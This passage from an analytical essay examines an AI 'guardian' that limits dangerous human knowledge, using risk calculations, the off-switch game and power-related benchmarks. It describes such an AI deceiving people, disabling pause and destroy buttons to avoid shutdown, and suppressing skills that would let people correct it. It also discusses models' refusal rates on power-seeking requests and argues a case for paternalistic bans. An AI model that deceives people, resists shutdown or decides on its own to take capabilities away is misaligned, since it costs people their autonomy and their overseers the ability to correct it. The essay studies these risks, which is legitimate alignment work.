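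A similar calculation works for a skill that people could use to kill each other. Suppose that the skill adds one goal to everybody's hundred and that a step is a year. The guardian would allow the skill only if it added less than about one in a million to each person's yearly chance of being killed. Righetti estimates that the chance of a deliberately caused epidemic is now about 0.15 percent a year. If such an epidemic killed a million people, each person's yearly risk would be about one in 5 million and the guardian would allow the skill, but it would forbid the skill if the epidemic killed 10 million, because the risk would then be about one in 500,000.

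The figure of one added goal is made up, but the calculation shows why this guardian would avoid broad bans. If learning biology added ten goals instead, the guardian would tolerate about nine times as much risk. It would also prefer interdiction wherever that worked, because people could then keep the rest of what they had learned.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) reach a similar conclusion without a formal analysis. They predict that the AI would be even less likely to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves. But they leave for future research how people affect each other's power, which is the main issue in a Type 1 vulnerability.

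The goal also allows deception. In one of the 2025 examples, two people can each cooperate or take advantage of the other. The AI makes each believe that the other will be aggressive, so both cooperate to be safe. This leaves them with more power overall than if they had known the truth. A guardian could similarly exaggerate the danger of a subject to keep people away from it.

### A floor under human capability

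Designers could instead forbid the guardian to let human capability fall below a certain level. Unlike a weight on autonomy, this strict floor would hold however great the danger. Heitzig and Potham mention a version in which total human power must never fall below its starting value. They warn that the guardian might be unable to satisfy this rule. For example, every option would break it if an epidemic was going to reduce everyone's power whatever the guardian did.

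A floor under total power would also let the guardian take away chemistry and make up for it with faster travel. To protect human capability, the floor would have to cover specific things people can do without the guardian. The designers might require that every region can grow its own food, repair its power grid and train enough scientists to check the guardian's work.

That would block the general conclusion that people should be less capable. But if someone discovered how to make a plague using skills that every region needed for medicine, the guardian could not remove those skills and would have to rely on interdiction. Designers could avoid this problem by allowing an exception for emergencies, but the guardian would probably decide what counted as one.

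### Accepting correction

If the guardian is corrigible, people can reverse a ban they come to regret. The off-switch game is a simple model of when a machine would want to let them. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let switching off be worth zero. If the robot is unsure about U and the person always decides correctly, asking first is worth

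E[max(U, 0)]

E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The expected value of letting the person decide is never less than E[U], the expected value of acting immediately, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Suppose the guardian thinks a ban on some subject has an 80 percent chance of doing people 10 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing them 20 units of harm. Imposing the ban immediately is worth 4 units on average. Asking people first is worth 8 if they always judge correctly. If they judge wrongly in a fraction e of cases, asking is worth 8 − 12e, so it is better only if they are wrong less than a third of the time. If the guardian is 99 percent sure that the ban is good, asking is better only if they are wrong less than about 2 percent of the time.

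Suppression weakens this restraint because people who know less make more mistakes, which gives the guardian less reason to ask them. The game also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is good for the person but is unsure what that is. A guardian told only to minimize catastrophes has no such uncertainty about its goal. People might have useful information about the danger, but the guardian would give no weight to their objection to losing their skills.

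An AI whose objective rewards human power has more reason to stop people from switching it off when they can do less without it. In one of Heitzig and Potham's calculations, a person can achieve about 100 goals with the AI's help, and at each step has a 1 percent chance of pressing a pause button and a 1 percent chance of pressing a destroy button. The AI disables both buttons only if the person could achieve no more than about one goal without it. Otherwise it disables the destroy button but leaves the pause button working. If the chance of pressing the destroy button is just 0.1 percent, the AI leaves both working for someone who could achieve at least 92 goals alone.

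Corrigibility can also make a machine easier to misuse. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) tested whether users could stop or exploit twelve language models. Seven were both stoppable and exploitable, two were neither, and only two accepted correction without being exploitable. This is a small sample on a single benchmark, but a guardian would need the same rare combination, because one that obeyed everybody would also obey anyone who captured it.

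### Written rules and tests of current models

AI developers have started to write rules about power for their models. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. A guardian that seized power for people's own good would presumably break both rules. It is less clear whether a guardian appointed by an elected world parliament would break them. Such a guardian could argue that its power was legitimate, and it could ban virology without interfering with elections.

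Martorell and colleagues also tested how 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, respond to 576 requests that would shift power and 192 control requests that models might refuse for other reasons. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 percent of requests to make someone else lose power with no gain to the user, and 23.6 percent of requests to take power from others. For requests to take power from others, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 percent when the target was an individual to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shifted power and rose by a factor of about 1.4 for the control requests.

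The models therefore seem more cautious about large power grabs and about giving power to AI, but they still helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Capability suppression is closest to the requests in which others lose power and the user gains none, and the models helped with about 85 percent of those. The models might behave differently when planning real actions, because the researchers had switched off their step-by-step reasoning and the requests did not specify any means.

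*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI assistants support people's ability to shape their own future. It gave each of 25 models 3,000 tests covering six behaviors, such as encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. In one test, a statistics student asks for help with a problem but does not want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked a guiding question and suggested an experiment, and scored 10 out of 10. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero.

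Overall, Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for human agency. Anthropic's models supported it most, but they did worst at avoiding value manipulation. In those tests, a user has an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and the model should respect it even if doing so costs the user money. The researchers chose harmless values to avoid triggering the models' safety filters, so the results don't show whether a model would put safety ahead of autonomy when the two conflict.

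*ManagerBench* (2025) tests a different conflict, between harm to people and operational benefits. All the models avoided harm more as the share of people affected increased, but a one-sentence instruction to put operational goals first made them significantly less safe. The exact wording of a guardian's goal could therefore matter a great deal.

### The case for paternalism

People already accept many limits on dangerous capability. They need a license to drive and a prescription for some drugs, and few object when a government vets the staff of a laboratory that handles anthrax. Goertzel compares his nanny to government, which he says people did not need in the Stone Age because they were few and had few dangerous technologies. Stricter limits are reasonable as technology becomes more dangerous.

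Someone who values autonomy can support such limits too. A person who gives up the ability to make a pandemic virus loses something they would almost certainly never use, and gains protection from others who might use it. This protects their autonomy as well, since people killed in a pandemic have none left. Bostrom similarly argues that people who value living in a sovereign state might reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative was as terrible as a nuclear holocaust.

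Consent could make such a bargain legitimate, but the vulnerable world hypothesis does not require it. Bostrom notes that, under the hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one dominant superpower to impose stability on everyone else in an emergency. If designers want the guardian to ask people first, they have to build that into its goal.

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) answers the objection that such models would be paternalistic by appealing to user choice, reversibility and transparency. These safeguards suggest what meaningful consent would involve, though the paper concedes that default settings and the way choices are presented can still steer people.

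A guardian would find all three harder to provide. It could not let individuals opt out of a ban on making plagues, because those who opted out might be the dangerous ones. People would have to decide collectively, and some would be outvoted. They could reverse a ban on buying DNA synthesizers within weeks, but a long ban on teaching virology would be much slower to undo, and people born under it would never have agreed to it. Transparency could also be dangerous, because a full explanation might spread the secret, as in Szilard's case.

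A narrow ban could still come close to meeting these conditions. It might expire every ten years unless people renewed it, and a panel of independent scientists could examine the secret evidence on their behalf. A ban on a whole science could not come close, because eventually nobody would be qualified to sit on the panel.
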